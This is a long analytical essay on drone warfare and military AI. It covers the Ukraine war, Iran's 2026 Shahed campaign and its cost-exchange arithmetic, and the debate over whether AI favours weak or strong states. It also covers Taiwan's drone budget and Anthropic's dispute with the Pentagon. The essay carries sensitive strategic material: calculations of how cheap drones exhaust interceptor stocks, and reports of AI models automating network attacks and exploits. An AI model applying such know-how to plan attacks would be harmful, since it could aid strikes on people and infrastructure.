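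The technological imperative explains where many of the parts came from. Ukraine started with Chinese camera drones, and its engineers later built guidance software from freely available computer-vision models. But the technology did not spread as soon as it existed. The Ukrainian fibre-optic drone of 2022 was not taken up for two years. It became a standard weapon after cable production expanded and Russia had shown what such drones could do. The growth in cable production supports the technological imperative, while Russia's example supports action and reaction. The timing does not show which mattered more.

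China has some power to slow both armies, because both depend on its motors, magnets and chips. Beijing has restricted exports of some drone parts, but this pushed Ukraine to make more of its own. Horowitz and colleagues put the share of Chinese components at about 38 per cent in 2025, whereas nearly all Ukrainian drones had relied on them in the first year of the war. Molloy, however, still finds an almost total dependence on China for certain parts.

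### How the war spreads the technology

The Ukrainian and Russian armies both take apart captured drones, and each has learned from the other. StrategyPage thinks Russia usually copies Ukrainian ideas after a few months or more, but Ukraine copied fibre-optic drones from Russia. Kostiuk and colleagues write that Russia's strength is mass production once it has settled on a design. Methods also spread beyond the war. Sutea writes that Sudanese militias, Mexican cartels and the Chinese army have all reportedly begun to use fibre-optic drones. They needed no licence from Ukraine or Russia, since the idea is easy to understand from published videos.

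Ukraine exports its drone technology partly through companies that set up abroad. Its factories could make about three times as much as the government can afford to buy, but export restrictions have kept manufacturers from freely selling the rest to other countries. Many have opened subsidiaries in Europe, where they can qualify for Western funding. Investors have also put money directly into Ukrainian companies, including $15 million into Swarmer in 2025. A subsidiary can pass on designs and experience that would outlast the war, and it gives its host country a drone industry with its own reasons to continue production.

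Governments are building similar links. A drone-making alliance between the European Union and Ukraine began work in September 2026, and Britain signed a deal for Ukrainian battlefield data to develop AI drone swarms, Powers reports. The data may be worth more than the drones, because a company can buy a quadcopter anywhere but cannot easily film thousands of real tanks under camouflage, in smoke and in snow. Kostiuk and colleagues fear that Russia and China will train their own models on data from the war, and argue that NATO countries should therefore speed up.

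Foreign manufacturers also take their products to Ukraine and learn from how they perform. The Hornet, an American-supplied drone that costs under $10,000 to make, is one of the guided middle-strike drones that Axe describes. Supplying drones to Ukraine gives the United States some of the experience of a country at war, even though it is not fighting.

Other armed forces are now buying drones because of these results, though slowly. By June 2026 the Pentagon had ordered 22,320 drones through its "drone dominance" programme but had received fewer than 3,000. Molloy urges Australia to start with 2026 technology rather than repeat Ukraine's lessons since 2022, and to keep updating it. Otherwise, a large stockpile could be out of date before anyone used it. Ukrainian engineers make major changes even to their long-range drones every four to six weeks, and FPV drones change even faster.

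## Iran and the cost of stopping cheap drones

In 2026 Iran used its Shahed attack drones, already known from the war in Ukraine, against the United States and its allies in the Persian Gulf. The war began on 28 February, when American and Israeli air strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran could not match its enemies' aircraft or ships, so it responded mainly with missiles and one-way attack drones, which fly into a target and explode.

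### What Iran launched and what got through

Iran's heaviest attack came at the start of its campaign. CSIS's *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* recorded 867 drones and 339 missiles on 1 March, then a combined 190 to 392 a day for the next week. About two thirds of the drones were launched at the United Arab Emirates, a commercial hub close to Iran. Iran also attacked Kuwait, Bahrain, Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which all host American forces.

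Sources disagree about the number of drones. The Washington Institute's *Iran’s Drone Strategy (Part 1)* estimates that Iran and its allies launched about 4,400 attack drones before the ceasefire of 7 April, and that defenders stopped about 90 per cent. But Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands American forces in the Middle East, testified in May that the American-led defence network had intercepted more than 6,000, according to *U.S. Admiral Says Operation EPIC FURY Rolled Back ‘40 Years’ of Iranian*. Interceptions can't exceed launches, so either the two figures cover different things or one of them is wrong. The Gulf governments' counts don't resolve the discrepancy because, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, it is unclear whether they include American interceptions.

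If the lower total is right, about 440 drones got through. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that one of them killed six American soldiers in an operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. FPRI's *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours of the Iran* (2026) reports that missiles and drones also hit an early-warning radar in Qatar and several radars belonging to THAAD, an American system for shooting down ballistic missiles. In the crowded sky, Kuwaiti forces shot down three American F-15E fighters by mistake.

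The Washington Post used satellite images to count 228 damaged structures on American bases. CSIS's *The War May Be Ending. What Did Epic Fury Cost?* estimates the repair cost at $4.0 billion to $9.4 billion, but finds little evidence that the attacks materially restricted American operations.

Iran aimed many of its early drones at landmarks such as high-rise buildings, but after the first few days it switched to airports, fuel stores, radars, ports and parked aircraft. Its crews also spread out and hid drones in tunnels and civilian buildings. American and Israeli bombing greatly reduced the number of launches, but in early April Iran and its allies were still launching 20 to 50 drones a day.

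The effect on shipping was larger than on bases. About a fifth of the world's oil passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war, and Iran threatened to attack ships there with drones and missiles, and did so several times. By 5 May only two merchant ships were known to have used a new route guarded by American forces, and hundreds more were stuck in the Gulf, according to Michigan Public's *The U.S. attempt to open the Strait of Hormuz tests the fragile* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *Iran’s capabilities ‘significantly degraded’ but still a threat to Strait of Hormuz* reported that Cooper thought bombing had "dramatically depleted" Iran's ability to stop trade but that shipping companies and insurers still took its threats seriously.

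Tankers began moving again in June under an interim deal (The Straits Times, *US-Iran deal takes effect, questions remain*, 2026). Traffic plunged again in July as the ceasefire broke down (Nurmamat, *Tanker transit through Strait of Hormuz plunges as US-Iran ceasefire fractures*, 2026). At the end of August, the United States and Iran exchanged fire for the first time in a month, and the Emirates intercepted an Iranian drone over its own waters (The Philadelphia Inquirer, *U.S., Iran exchange attacks after monthlong lull in fighting*, 2026).

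Drones alone did not close the strait. Iran also had missiles and small armed boats, and the United States blockaded Iran for about two months. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Strait of Hormuz Traffic Faced a Long Road to Recovery* lists sea mines, transit fees, damaged infrastructure and mistrust among the obstacles to normal traffic.

### One drone and one interceptor

The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to stop a weapon divided by what the attacker spends to send it. A Shahed drone costs roughly $35,000 to make, according to Oman Observer's *How Iran's low-tech drones have cost the US* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. The newest interceptor for the Patriot, the US Army's standard air-defence system, costs $3.9 million, according to Small Wars Journal's *Part 3* (2026), which summarises a CSIS study. Firing one interceptor at one drone therefore gives a ratio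 of about 111. American protocol is to fire at least two, and two give a ratio of about 223.

A salvo of 100 drones would cost Iran $3.5 million. The table shows the cost of stopping all of them with different weapons. The prices for the Coyote, a small American interceptor, and the Merops, an interceptor drone, come from Scharre (2026).

| Defence against 100 drones | Bill | Cost-exchange ratio |
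|---|---|---|
| Two Patriots per drone, $3.9 million each | $780 million | 223 |
| One Patriot per drone | $390 million | 111 |
| One Coyote per drone, $125,000 each | $12.5 million | 3.6 |
| One Merops per drone, $15,000 each | $1.5 million | 0.4 |

The price of the drone is the least certain number. Most estimates fall between $20,000 and $50,000, but Jacobin's *David and Goliath* (2026), an opinion piece, cites one as low as $4,000. Cooper implied a higher price when he told Congress in May that Iran no longer used $35,000 drones, according to Binnie (2026), in *Iran conflict 2026*. A single Patriot costs 975 times as much as a $4,000 drone and 78 times as much as a $50,000 one. Even if Iran's newer drones cost ten times the usual estimate, a Patriot would cost 11 times as much as the drone.

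The Patriot rows show a worst case that did not happen in the war. Firing two Patriots at each of the 867 drones on 1 March would have taken 1,734 missiles, about three quarters of the American stock. American forces used between 1,060 and 1,430 in the first 39 days, and they needed many of those for ballistic missiles. Cheaper weapons or interceptors fired by allies must have shot down most of the drones.

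### What the ratio leaves out

Holding fire saves the $7.8 million cost of two Patriots, but the drone may then hit something. The radar in Qatar was worth nearly $1.1 billion, so on cost alone, firing two Patriots to protect it makes sense if the drone has more than a 0.7 per cent chance of destroying it. *Missile and Interceptor Cost Estimates During the U.S.-Israel-Iran War*, published by the pro-Israel think tank JINSA, estimates that interceptors worth about $1.5 billion prevented $15 billion of property damage in Israel during the shorter war of June 2025. That estimate covers missile strikes, which do more damage than drones, so it doesn't directly apply to drone attacks.

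The number of interceptors in stock may matter more than their price. The United States had about 2,330 Patriots of the newest type before the war. By late July it had between 759 and 827 left, according to CSIS estimates reported by Stars and Stripes (2026). A replacement takes about three and a half years to arrive. Some Gulf states had used a larger share of their Patriots during the spring. Fox News reported JINSA estimates that Bahrain had used up to 87 per cent, and the Emirates and Kuwait about 75 per cent.

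"What scares me is that we will run out of these things," Tom Karako, a missile-defence specialist at CSIS, told the New York Times. Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said the armed forces have everything they need, according to Gulf News' *Renewed Iran war raises US missile supply concerns* (2026). But Park, in *Renewed Iran War Would Test Diminished Interceptor Inventories*, warns that commanders may have to take more risks, because no other land-based system can do what Patriot and THAAD do against ballistic missiles. Besides costing money, firing a Patriot at a drone could therefore leave nothing to stop a ballistic missile that arrives later.

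Iran also lost far more than the drones it launched. At $35,000 each, 4,400 drones cost about $154 million, but by American military estimates, bombing damaged or destroyed as much as 85 per cent of Iran's drone arsenal and the factories behind it. The Times of Israel's *Brad Cooper* (2026) reported that Cooper said in May that only 10 per cent of the drones remained. Intelligence sources were less confident in early April, telling CNN that thousands of attack drones survived, according to The Soufan Center (2026). The heavier bombing in the last week before the ceasefire may explain part of the difference.

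Finally, the United States had cheaper ways to stop drones but too few of them. A fighter can shoot one down with a guided rocket from about six miles away, but patrols were not always available. The Coyote has a range of up to nine miles, but the Pentagon had bought relatively few. Rapid-firing guns are cheap to use, but they reach only about a mile, which leaves less than a minute before impact. The Pentagon spent over $1 billion on laser research in 2024 and has not yet used lasers in the field. It sent thousands of Merops drones to the region after the war began, though it is unclear whether troops used them.

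Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, told the New York Times that drone defence had been a priority for years but "there has not been the impetus to scale a solution". The ratio of 111 resulted partly from what the Pentagon had chosen to buy. It could fall considerably if American forces had enough interceptor drones, which Ukraine makes for even less than a Merops costs.

### How much of this was AI

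Iran's campaign needed very little AI. Crews enter a destination before launch, and the drone flies there. A Shahed used this way is closer to a slow, cheap cruise missile, and it is not an autonomous weapon because a person has already chosen the target.

CSIS found that Iran's strikes on bases were precise, with no stray craters in the satellite images. It attributes this mostly to agents on the ground and to target lists that Iran had decades to prepare. It also thinks Russia or China may have helped locate mobile targets. Debris in the Emirates suggests Iran also used at least one Russian-made version of the Shahed with jam-resistant navigation. Such navigation helps a drone reach its coordinates but does not choose or recognise a target.

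A drone that flies to preset coordinates can hit a building, but hitting a moving ship requires a human operator, a homing sensor or software that recognises ships. AI could therefore make cheap drones considerably more dangerous to shipping than the ones Iran mostly used.

The United States used far more AI than Iran did. Cooper said on 11 March that AI systems "help us sift through vast amounts of data in seconds". The Maven Smart System now includes large language models, and Scharre thinks the Iran campaign was probably their first significant use on a battlefield. AI ranked targets and helped planners put together strikes while commanders redirected aircraft already in flight.

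The White House counted 13,000 targets struck in the first 38 days, including 1,450 industrial sites. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *How AI-enabled Targeting Could Intensify Global Arms Competition* repeats a report that American forces hit more targets in the first four days than in six months against the Islamic State group. The comparison is weak evidence of AI's contribution, because Iran has thousands of fixed military sites and the Islamic State had few.

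The same article argues that faster targeting gives armed forces a reason to buy more missiles, because a list of targets is useless without weapons to hit them. FPRI counted 5,197 munitions of all kinds used by the American-led coalition in the first 96 hours, which would cost $10 billion to $16 billion to replace. But the article concedes that there is no evidence AI caused the higher demand. The war shows that cheap drones can help a weaker state, but not that AI can, because the stronger side had most of the AI.

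### Outlasting a stronger enemy

Iran used its drones as guerrillas use raids, to put the stronger side under more strain than it could bear for long. Although defenders stopped nine out of ten drones, the attacks still used up interceptors, kept air-defence crews on constant alert and frightened shipping companies.

Suppose a defender has 800 Patriot missiles, receives 600 more a year and fires two at every drone. An attacker that launches 20 drones a day, at a daily cost of $700,000, exhausts the stock in three weeks. Raising deliveries to 2,000 a year, which the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, plans to reach by 2030, would add only about two days. But if guns and interceptor drones first stop nine out of ten drones, the Patriots last about 11 months at the current delivery rate and never run out at the higher one.

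Cheap defences therefore do much more than extra Patriots to defeat this strategy. But they have to be in the right places, and a country has many more power stations, ports and desalination plants than it has air-defence crews.

The United States could afford the military cost of the war, which CSIS estimated at around $40 billion, about 4 per cent of the Pentagon's 2026 budget. The Pentagon's own estimate had reached $48.3 billion by November. The wider economic damage was harder to bear. One estimate from Moody's, cited by CSIS, put the cost to Americans at $132 billion. If Iran's strategy worked, it did so mainly through the oil market. High fuel prices made the war unpopular, which probably contributed to the Republicans' defeat in the November elections.

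Russia launched more than 10,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine over nearly the same period, and Ukraine stopped a similar share. The Washington Institute points out that Iran's smaller campaign had much greater strategic effects, because many of its targets were only 100 to 300 kilometres away and were vital to the world's energy supply.

Iran did not clearly win. It lost its supreme leader and much of its arms industry, and reports put the number of civilians killed at 1,700. Unlike a guerrilla band, a state has ministries, ports and factories that an enemy can keep bombing.

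### The Houthis in the Red Sea

The Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, had already shown that an armed group could disrupt merchant shipping with similar weapons. In November 2023 they began attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea, saying they were acting in support of Palestinians in Gaza. Over the next 14 months they attacked more than 100 vessels with drones and missiles, sank two and killed four sailors. Many shipping companies sent their vessels around southern Africa instead, a much longer and more expensive route.

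The Houthis needed only enough successful attacks in the Red Sea to keep the risk believable to shipping companies. Most ships that sailed through were never hit, but a company deciding whether to send a ship worth tens of millions of dollars has to consider the crew, the cargo and the insurance premium as well as the odds of being hit.

American warships shot down many of the drones, often with missiles that cost far more than their targets. The United States then bombed Yemen heavily from March 2025 until a truce in May, in which the Houthis agreed not to attack American ships. The Houthis sank two more merchant ships that July. In October 2026 they launched drones and missiles at airports in Saudi Arabia.

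Iran supplied many of the Houthis' weapons and parts, so their success does not prove that any armed group could do the same. Militias in Iraq and Syria caused similar trouble on a smaller scale. When they attacked American troops in 2023 and 2024, the troops had so few Coyote interceptors that soldiers moved them between eight bases almost daily, according to a think-tank report cited by the New York Times.

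### Copying the drones and paying for defences

Other weak states have an obvious reason to copy Iran. For the price of one Patriot interceptor, a government could buy about 110 Shaheds, and it would not need an air force to use them. Scharre expects more countries and armed groups to acquire such drones, with better guidance. The Houthis were already using them before the war, and no clear case has emerged of a weaker state changing its purchases because of what Iran did, though only a few months have passed. Other states may also struggle to repeat Iran's results, because few sit beside a strait that carries a fifth of the world's oil.

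The clearest imitators of Iran's Shahed drone so far are strong states. Russia now mass-produces its own version. The United States has built LUCAS, which CSIS's *Iran War Cost Estimate Update* describes as an American clone of the Shahed. Cooper said the war was the first time American forces had used one-way attack drones of this size in combat. They used only a small number because LUCAS was not yet in serial production.

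Spending on defence against drones is also rising, though not only because of Iran. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon's 2027 request included $21 billion for counter-drone technology, munitions and advanced aircraft combined. A year earlier, the Pentagon requested $3.1 billion for counter-drone weapons alone. CSIS notes that the Pentagon finished the 2027 request before the war began, so the war in Ukraine is a more likely cause of that increase than Iran's campaign, which came too late to affect it.

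Later decisions are better evidence. In July the Pentagon announced a seven-year, $58.6 billion deal with Lockheed Martin for Patriot interceptors. It has also requested $21 billion for munitions in a separate bill to cover the costs of the war. The Gulf states appear to be moving towards cheaper, layered defences, partly with Ukrainian advice.

The Patriot deal is by far the largest of these purchases. It would pay for about 15,000 interceptors at $3.9 million each, which the United States needs against ballistic missiles even if no one attacks with drones. The Senate has not yet passed its draft budget, which includes $2 billion for a counter-drone task force. If the Pentagon spent all of that on interceptor drones at the price of a Merops, it could buy about 130,000.

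## Whether AI favours weaker or stronger states

The war with Iran did not settle whether AI itself helps weak states or strong ones, because Iran's cheap drones contained very little AI. Two essays published four days apart in June 2026 reached opposite conclusions on the question.

### The case that AI narrows the gap

In *Losing the War of the Future* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Scharre argues that the United States no longer has an advantage in the two technologies now changing war, drones and AI. The United States long led in stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons because few countries could copy them. But drones are widely available, and private companies develop AI and sell it around the world. Scharre expects that within months China's military will have models as good as those used against Iran, and thinks that "every military and nonstate group on the planet" will get similar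 tools.

His best example is Ukraine, which sank 13 Russian ships in two years with drone boats and anti-ship missiles. A drone boat costs about $300,000 and can cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions. Some of his examples from Iran are less relevant because they involve missiles, a much older technology. Iran used them to destroy an American E-3 radar aircraft, which left only 15 in the fleet, and to hit five refuelling planes.

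Scharre thinks states with equal access to a technology can still differ in power. Britain was the first to develop aircraft carriers, but fell behind Japan and the United States partly because it put the air force in charge of naval aviation. He also cites the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that opponents in land wars between 1956 and 1992 were on average less than three years apart in military technology. If opponents in most wars have similar technology, how they use it probably matters more than the technology itself.

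Scharre compares computing power to factories in the industrial age, which largely determined how strong a country could become. This comparison fits badly with the rest of the essay. If he is right, AI will favour countries that can afford large data centres, even when everyone has the same models. His argument applies better to the gap between the United States and China than to the gap between either of them and a small state.

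### The case that AI widens it

Charles Ferguson (2026), in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, calls the idea that drone warfare inherently favours smaller countries "flatly wrong". Ferguson, a technology investor and film-maker, expects drone warfare to develop like the internet industry, in which a few giant firms replaced many small ones. He expects a major power to launch tens or hundreds of thousands of drones a day, too many for people to direct, so AI in large data centres would have to. Ferguson thinks the United States could have destroyed most of Iran's weapons with such a force, and possibly kept the Strait of Hormuz open, though nobody has ever fought with one.

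In his account, military power will depend on drone factories, AI infrastructure, training data and the ability to organise all of these well. A large economy helps with the first two but much less with the others. His list of winners and losers reflects this. China gains most, Russia and Western Europe lose, and Ukraine is becoming a leader. The list is odd support for his claim that AI "strongly favors major powers", which he makes only for cases where all else is equal. He accepts that many second-tier powers will acquire significant drone forces. He has money in six AI venture funds and in Nvidia, so he could profit if governments took his advice.

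Carnegie AI Safety's newsletter article *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* argues that strong states will win because they have better information. Today's terminal guidance is cheap because it does little. Ukraine's TFL-1 module, for example, costs $150 to $620. The article describes a hypothetical drone with an onboard large language model that plans and carries out the whole mission. The model might also be cheap, but its performance would be limited by the information it received. The United States and China have satellites, aircraft and intelligence agencies to supply that information. By 2024 the American Maven system drew on 179 live data feeds. A drone already circling over enemy territory could use such feeds to attack a new target in minutes instead of hours.

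For this to work, the data has to reach the drone despite jamming, and the article suggests using narrow optical links to get it there. The argument also depends on superpowers having the best data, but Ferguson thinks Ukraine has better training data than China, which has not fought a war since 1979. A weak state also needs little fresh information to hit a refinery that has stood in the same place for forty years. Better information would help strong states most against moving targets far from home.

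### When a shared technology helps the weaker side

A rich state can normally buy more of a new weapon, and better versions of it, than a poor state can, so the poor state will gain more only if there is some particular reason. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone?* gives several possible reasons, mainly for wars between insurgents and governments, but does not predict which side autonomous weapons will help.

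A weapon may be useful only against something that the stronger side has. Shoulder-fired Stinger missiles, for example, are valuable only against an army with helicopters.

The weapon may also have diminishing marginal returns, where each extra unit adds less than the one before. The article raises the question of whether 20 autonomous drones in a firefight are worth at least ten times as much as one. Suppose a weapon's value is proportional to spending raised to the power α, and one state spends ten times as much as another. The richer state gets ten times the value if α is 1 and about 16 times if α is 1.2. If α is 0.5, it gets only 3.2 times the value, so the weapon narrows the gap. States with small nuclear arsenals deter states with large ones because the returns diminish so steeply. High fixed costs favour richer states. If drones are useless without a satellite network, a state that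 cannot afford the satellites gains nothing from cheap drones.

The weaker side also needs access to large numbers of parts, and software that works in combat may need training data that nobody publishes. However, insurgents may accept errors that a democratic government would not.

Whether AI favours weaker or stronger states also depends on what it costs to counter AI weapons and who can pay. In the late nineteenth century, some French naval thinkers expected cheap torpedo boats to make Britain's big ships too vulnerable to use. Navies responded with nets, fast-firing guns and destroyers, a new kind of small, fast ship. If expensive lasers turn out to be the only good defence against drone swarms, governments will have a defence that insurgents lack.

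### Access to models, chips and parts

Weaker states can get AI models fairly easily, because developers of "open-weight" models publish the model itself for anyone to download, run and modify. Raschka estimates that the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, is three months behind closed models available to the public, counting from when one of them first reached the same score. The gap was only 64 days when Kimi came out in November, and it grows every day until a better open model appears.

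Other estimates of how far open-weight models trail the frontier vary with the ability tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for general ability and for cyber skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports cyber tests that Britain's AI Security Institute ran itself. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates public tests from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see.

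| What the test measured | Gap between open and closed models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, best Chinese model, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, best American model, December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| General ability, average for January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Cyber skills, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber skills, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
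| Public benchmarks, undated | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Private benchmarks, undated | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that some open models do better on familiar tests than on real work. But even ten months is short compared with the years armed forces usually take to adopt software. A bigger worry for a small state is that the best open models come from Chinese companies, which could stop publishing them. The state would then have to use American open models, which are about three months further behind.

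Advanced chips are harder to get than models. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before. A poor army can therefore run a good model, though perhaps not many copies at once. Its supply of advanced chips may also depend on US government decisions. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China in January 2026, after years of tightening controls, but none had arrived by April.

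Reliance on Chinese drone parts is less of a problem for Iran than for Taiwan, whose likely enemy is also the main supplier.

Many middle powers are responding with plans for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that they control themselves. Bego lists the European Union, Israel, South Korea, Britain and Ukraine among those developing their own industries for AI with civilian and military uses. Few of them can compete to build the most advanced models. Bego thinks they have better prospects in spreading AI through their economies and finding new uses for it, especially with cheap open models. Some governments accept higher costs or less mature products in return for independence. The spending protects them in case a foreign supplier cuts them off, so it may be worthwhile even if their models never match the best. The plans could also leave allies with systems that do not work together.

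### Attack drones, cyber operations and intelligence

Attack drones currently help weaker states most, because a strong state has more bases, ships and power stations to defend. In the Black Sea, for example, Ukraine used drones against Russian warships and had few warships of its own for Russia to attack in return. Drone parts are also cheap and fairly easy to buy. But counter-measures are improving. Interceptor drones resemble the destroyers that navies built to hunt torpedo boats, and a rich state can buy far more interceptors than a weak one once it decides to. Attack drones are also much better at causing damage than at taking territory, so they help a weak state resist more than they help it conquer.

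In cyber operations, weaker states get new AI abilities soon after stronger ones do. Frederick Kempe of the Atlantic Council saw Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign that the advantage will go to whoever harnesses AI first. Anthropic delayed the model's public release and let selected technology companies use it to find and fix flaws. But Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* argues that nobody can keep such abilities from hostile users any longer. AISI's results suggest that the head start lasts months. In one test, models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network that would take an expert about 20 hours. The open Chinese model GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier, at roughly half the price. The network had no defenders watching it, so real attacks would be harder.

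A weak state can also attack software that has not yet been updated. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Software makers' fixes eventually protect small countries too, so a country's advantage may depend less on its wealth than on how quickly it installs them.

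Large-scale intelligence analysis favours strong states. Satellites, data storage and chips have high fixed costs, and more sensors give a state's AI more data to analyse. The Georgetown article predicts that surveillance will help regular forces more than insurgents, and notes that mistakes matter less when the alternative is not looking at all. The OpenAI paper by Pruet and colleagues suggests that general models for planning and understanding events may change security more than narrow tools such as image recognition. If so, the capability that most favours strong states may also be the most important. But decoys and tunnels are cheap counter-measures, and a country defending a small territory needs to watch much less of the world than the United States does.

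### Taiwan's drone budget

On 25 November 2025 Taiwan's president, Lai Ching-te, promised to raise defence spending to 3.3 per cent of GDP in 2026 and 5 per cent by 2030. He proposed a special budget of NT$1.25 trillion (about $40 billion) for American weapons, Taiwan's own arms industry and an air-defence network called T-Dome. Brookings' *Defense in a democracy* attributes the plan as much to American pressure as to China's military build-up.

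About a third of the money was for domestic programmes, including more than 200,000 drones, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Taiwan’s Special Defense Budget Bill Passes with Drastic Cuts*. An official told the Taipei Times (2026) that the proposal also funded AI to speed up "kill chains". Drones suit Taiwan for the same reason that Stingers suit an army facing helicopters. Only China would have to send large, slow ships across the strait.

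After six months of deadlock, Taiwan's opposition parties, which control the legislature, passed a NT$780 billion budget on 8 May 2026 that covered only American weapons. The European Values Center's *Taiwan’s Defense Budget Deadlock Reaches New Stage* explains that the budget kept howitzers, rocket launchers and anti-armour missiles but dropped the drones. It set aside NT$480 billion for an arms package that Washington had not yet announced, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan passes U.S. arms bill with spending ceiling of US$24.8 billion*. The opposition said it had a duty to prevent inflated spending. One of its legislators told TaiwanPlus, in *Defense Budget Compromise*, that some of the omitted items could go into the ordinary annual budget.

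In June the cabinet tried again with an NT$210 billion bill to buy 208,200 attack drones, 1,446 reconnaissance drones and 1,320 attack boats by the end of 2031, according to The Online Citizen's *Executive Yuan approves NT$210 billion special bill to procure domestic drones* (2026). On 27 August the opposition passed its own law instead, by 60 votes to 50. Focus Taiwan's *Legislature passes drone procurement bill with US$7.56bn spending cap* (2026) reports that the law caps spending at NT$240 billion, or NT$40 billion a year for six years, though the legislature can approve more.

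The cabinet's plan would have averaged about NT$39 billion a year, so the two sides wanted to spend almost the same amount but disagreed about control over the spending. Under the opposition's law, the government has to negotiate the money every year. Analysts told Focus Taiwan that this could slow purchases. In September, the cabinet asked for another NT$145.7 billion for drones and air defence, as Nishanth P and Sankar reported in *Taiwan proposes USD4.6 billion addition to defence budget*.

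The cabinet's order for attack drones was large for Taiwan but roughly equal to what Ukraine used in one month of 2025. Taiwan might need fewer, because an invasion fleet would be a concentrated target. But a Chinese blockade could stop it from importing more. According to FAPA's *Taiwan’s Legislature Passes US$7.56B Drone Act* (2026), the new law favours suppliers outside China. This preference will probably make each drone more expensive. The law covers uncrewed vehicles, so it does not obviously restore the money for AI kill chains.

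### Whether the money flows either way

Scharre and Ferguson disagree about whom AI favours, but both want the United States to buy many more drones and much more AI. This supports the idea that investment continues whichever of them is right. If AI helps weak states, strong ones need new defences, and if it helps strong states, weak ones have to catch up or find a patron. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because a need to respond does not always lead to more spending on AI.

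A strong state can withdraw from positions abroad instead of paying to defend them, but no government can do the same with its own cities. The United States, for example, could close a distant base if drones made it too expensive to protect. The Georgetown article also raises the possibility that drones could deter foreign armies from keeping troops in a country if there were no good counter-measure.

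Catching up can be cheap for weak states because free AI models save them the cost of developing their own, although they still have to pay for chips and training. But if AI has increasing returns, catching up may be hopeless. A small state that spends a tenth as much as its rival would then get far less than a tenth of the benefit, and it may do better to spend the money on sea mines, tunnels or even nuclear weapons.

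A patron can replace a state's own military spending almost completely, as NATO does for Iceland, which has no army. But patrons often want something in return. After Taiwan's legislature cut the defence budget in May, a senior American official said Washington was disappointed, according to The Standard's *Taiwan considers resubmitting request for rejected defence budget items*. Reliance on the United States raised Taiwan's total defence spending and directed much of it to American weapons rather than Taiwanese drones.

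Taiwan's opposition mostly objected to how the government wanted to spend the money, and it voted for drones less than four months after the May vote. The May vote therefore does not seem to have been a judgement that howitzers and rockets were better value than drones, though a country that expects to fight in thick fog or forest could reasonably reach that conclusion. *Between Beijing and the Budget* (Liao and Marcrum, 2026) also emphasises domestic politics. A dispute over who controlled the budget held up the drone money, even though China's threat to Taiwan did not ease during those months.

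## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Governments buy much of their military AI from private companies, so a company could in theory slow a build-up by refusing to sell. In 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon punished Anthropic and gave the work to competitors. Google had refused in a similar way eight years earlier.

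### Google and Project Maven

In 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter opposing their company's work on Project Maven, the Pentagon's image-analysis programme. That June, Google announced that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

Maven continued to grow without Google, though it might have grown even faster with Google's engineers. Palantir became its main contractor and in 2024 won a $480 million contract for the Maven Smart System. A year later, the Pentagon raised the contract's limit to about $1.3 billion. Google had told its staff that its own contract was worth $9 million, though that was for a much smaller job.

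In February 2025, Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. To explain the change, two of its executives cited a global competition for leadership in AI and said democracies should lead. Google also had a commercial reason to return to military work, since its competitors were selling to the Pentagon. That December, the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil with Google's Gemini model.

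### The demand for "all lawful uses"

Most of the undisputed facts about Anthropic's case come from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic let them use it for foreign intelligence analysis and even offensive cyber operations, but not for the two purposes in dispute. It had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not see what the Pentagon did with the model. The company's July 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years.

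That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses", a demand that Hegseth's January memorandum extended to all new AI contracts. Anthropic cut 25 pages of restrictions down to two conditions, according to *US AI arms race* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

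Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said the Pentagon had "many other vendors to choose from" that had never raised them. He said he would declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk if it did not agree within three days. Congress created that label mainly to keep out suppliers who might sabotage military systems for a hostile power. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force the company to provide Claude without limits. Together, the threats implied that Claude was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February.

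### Sanctions and court rulings

The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, but gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then barred military contractors from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, even activity unrelated to defence. In early March he formally declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had to challenge the two declarations in different courts, one in California and one in Washington, D.C.

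| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | California | Blocks the measures for the time being |
| 8 April | Washington | Refuses to suspend the label under a 2018 law |
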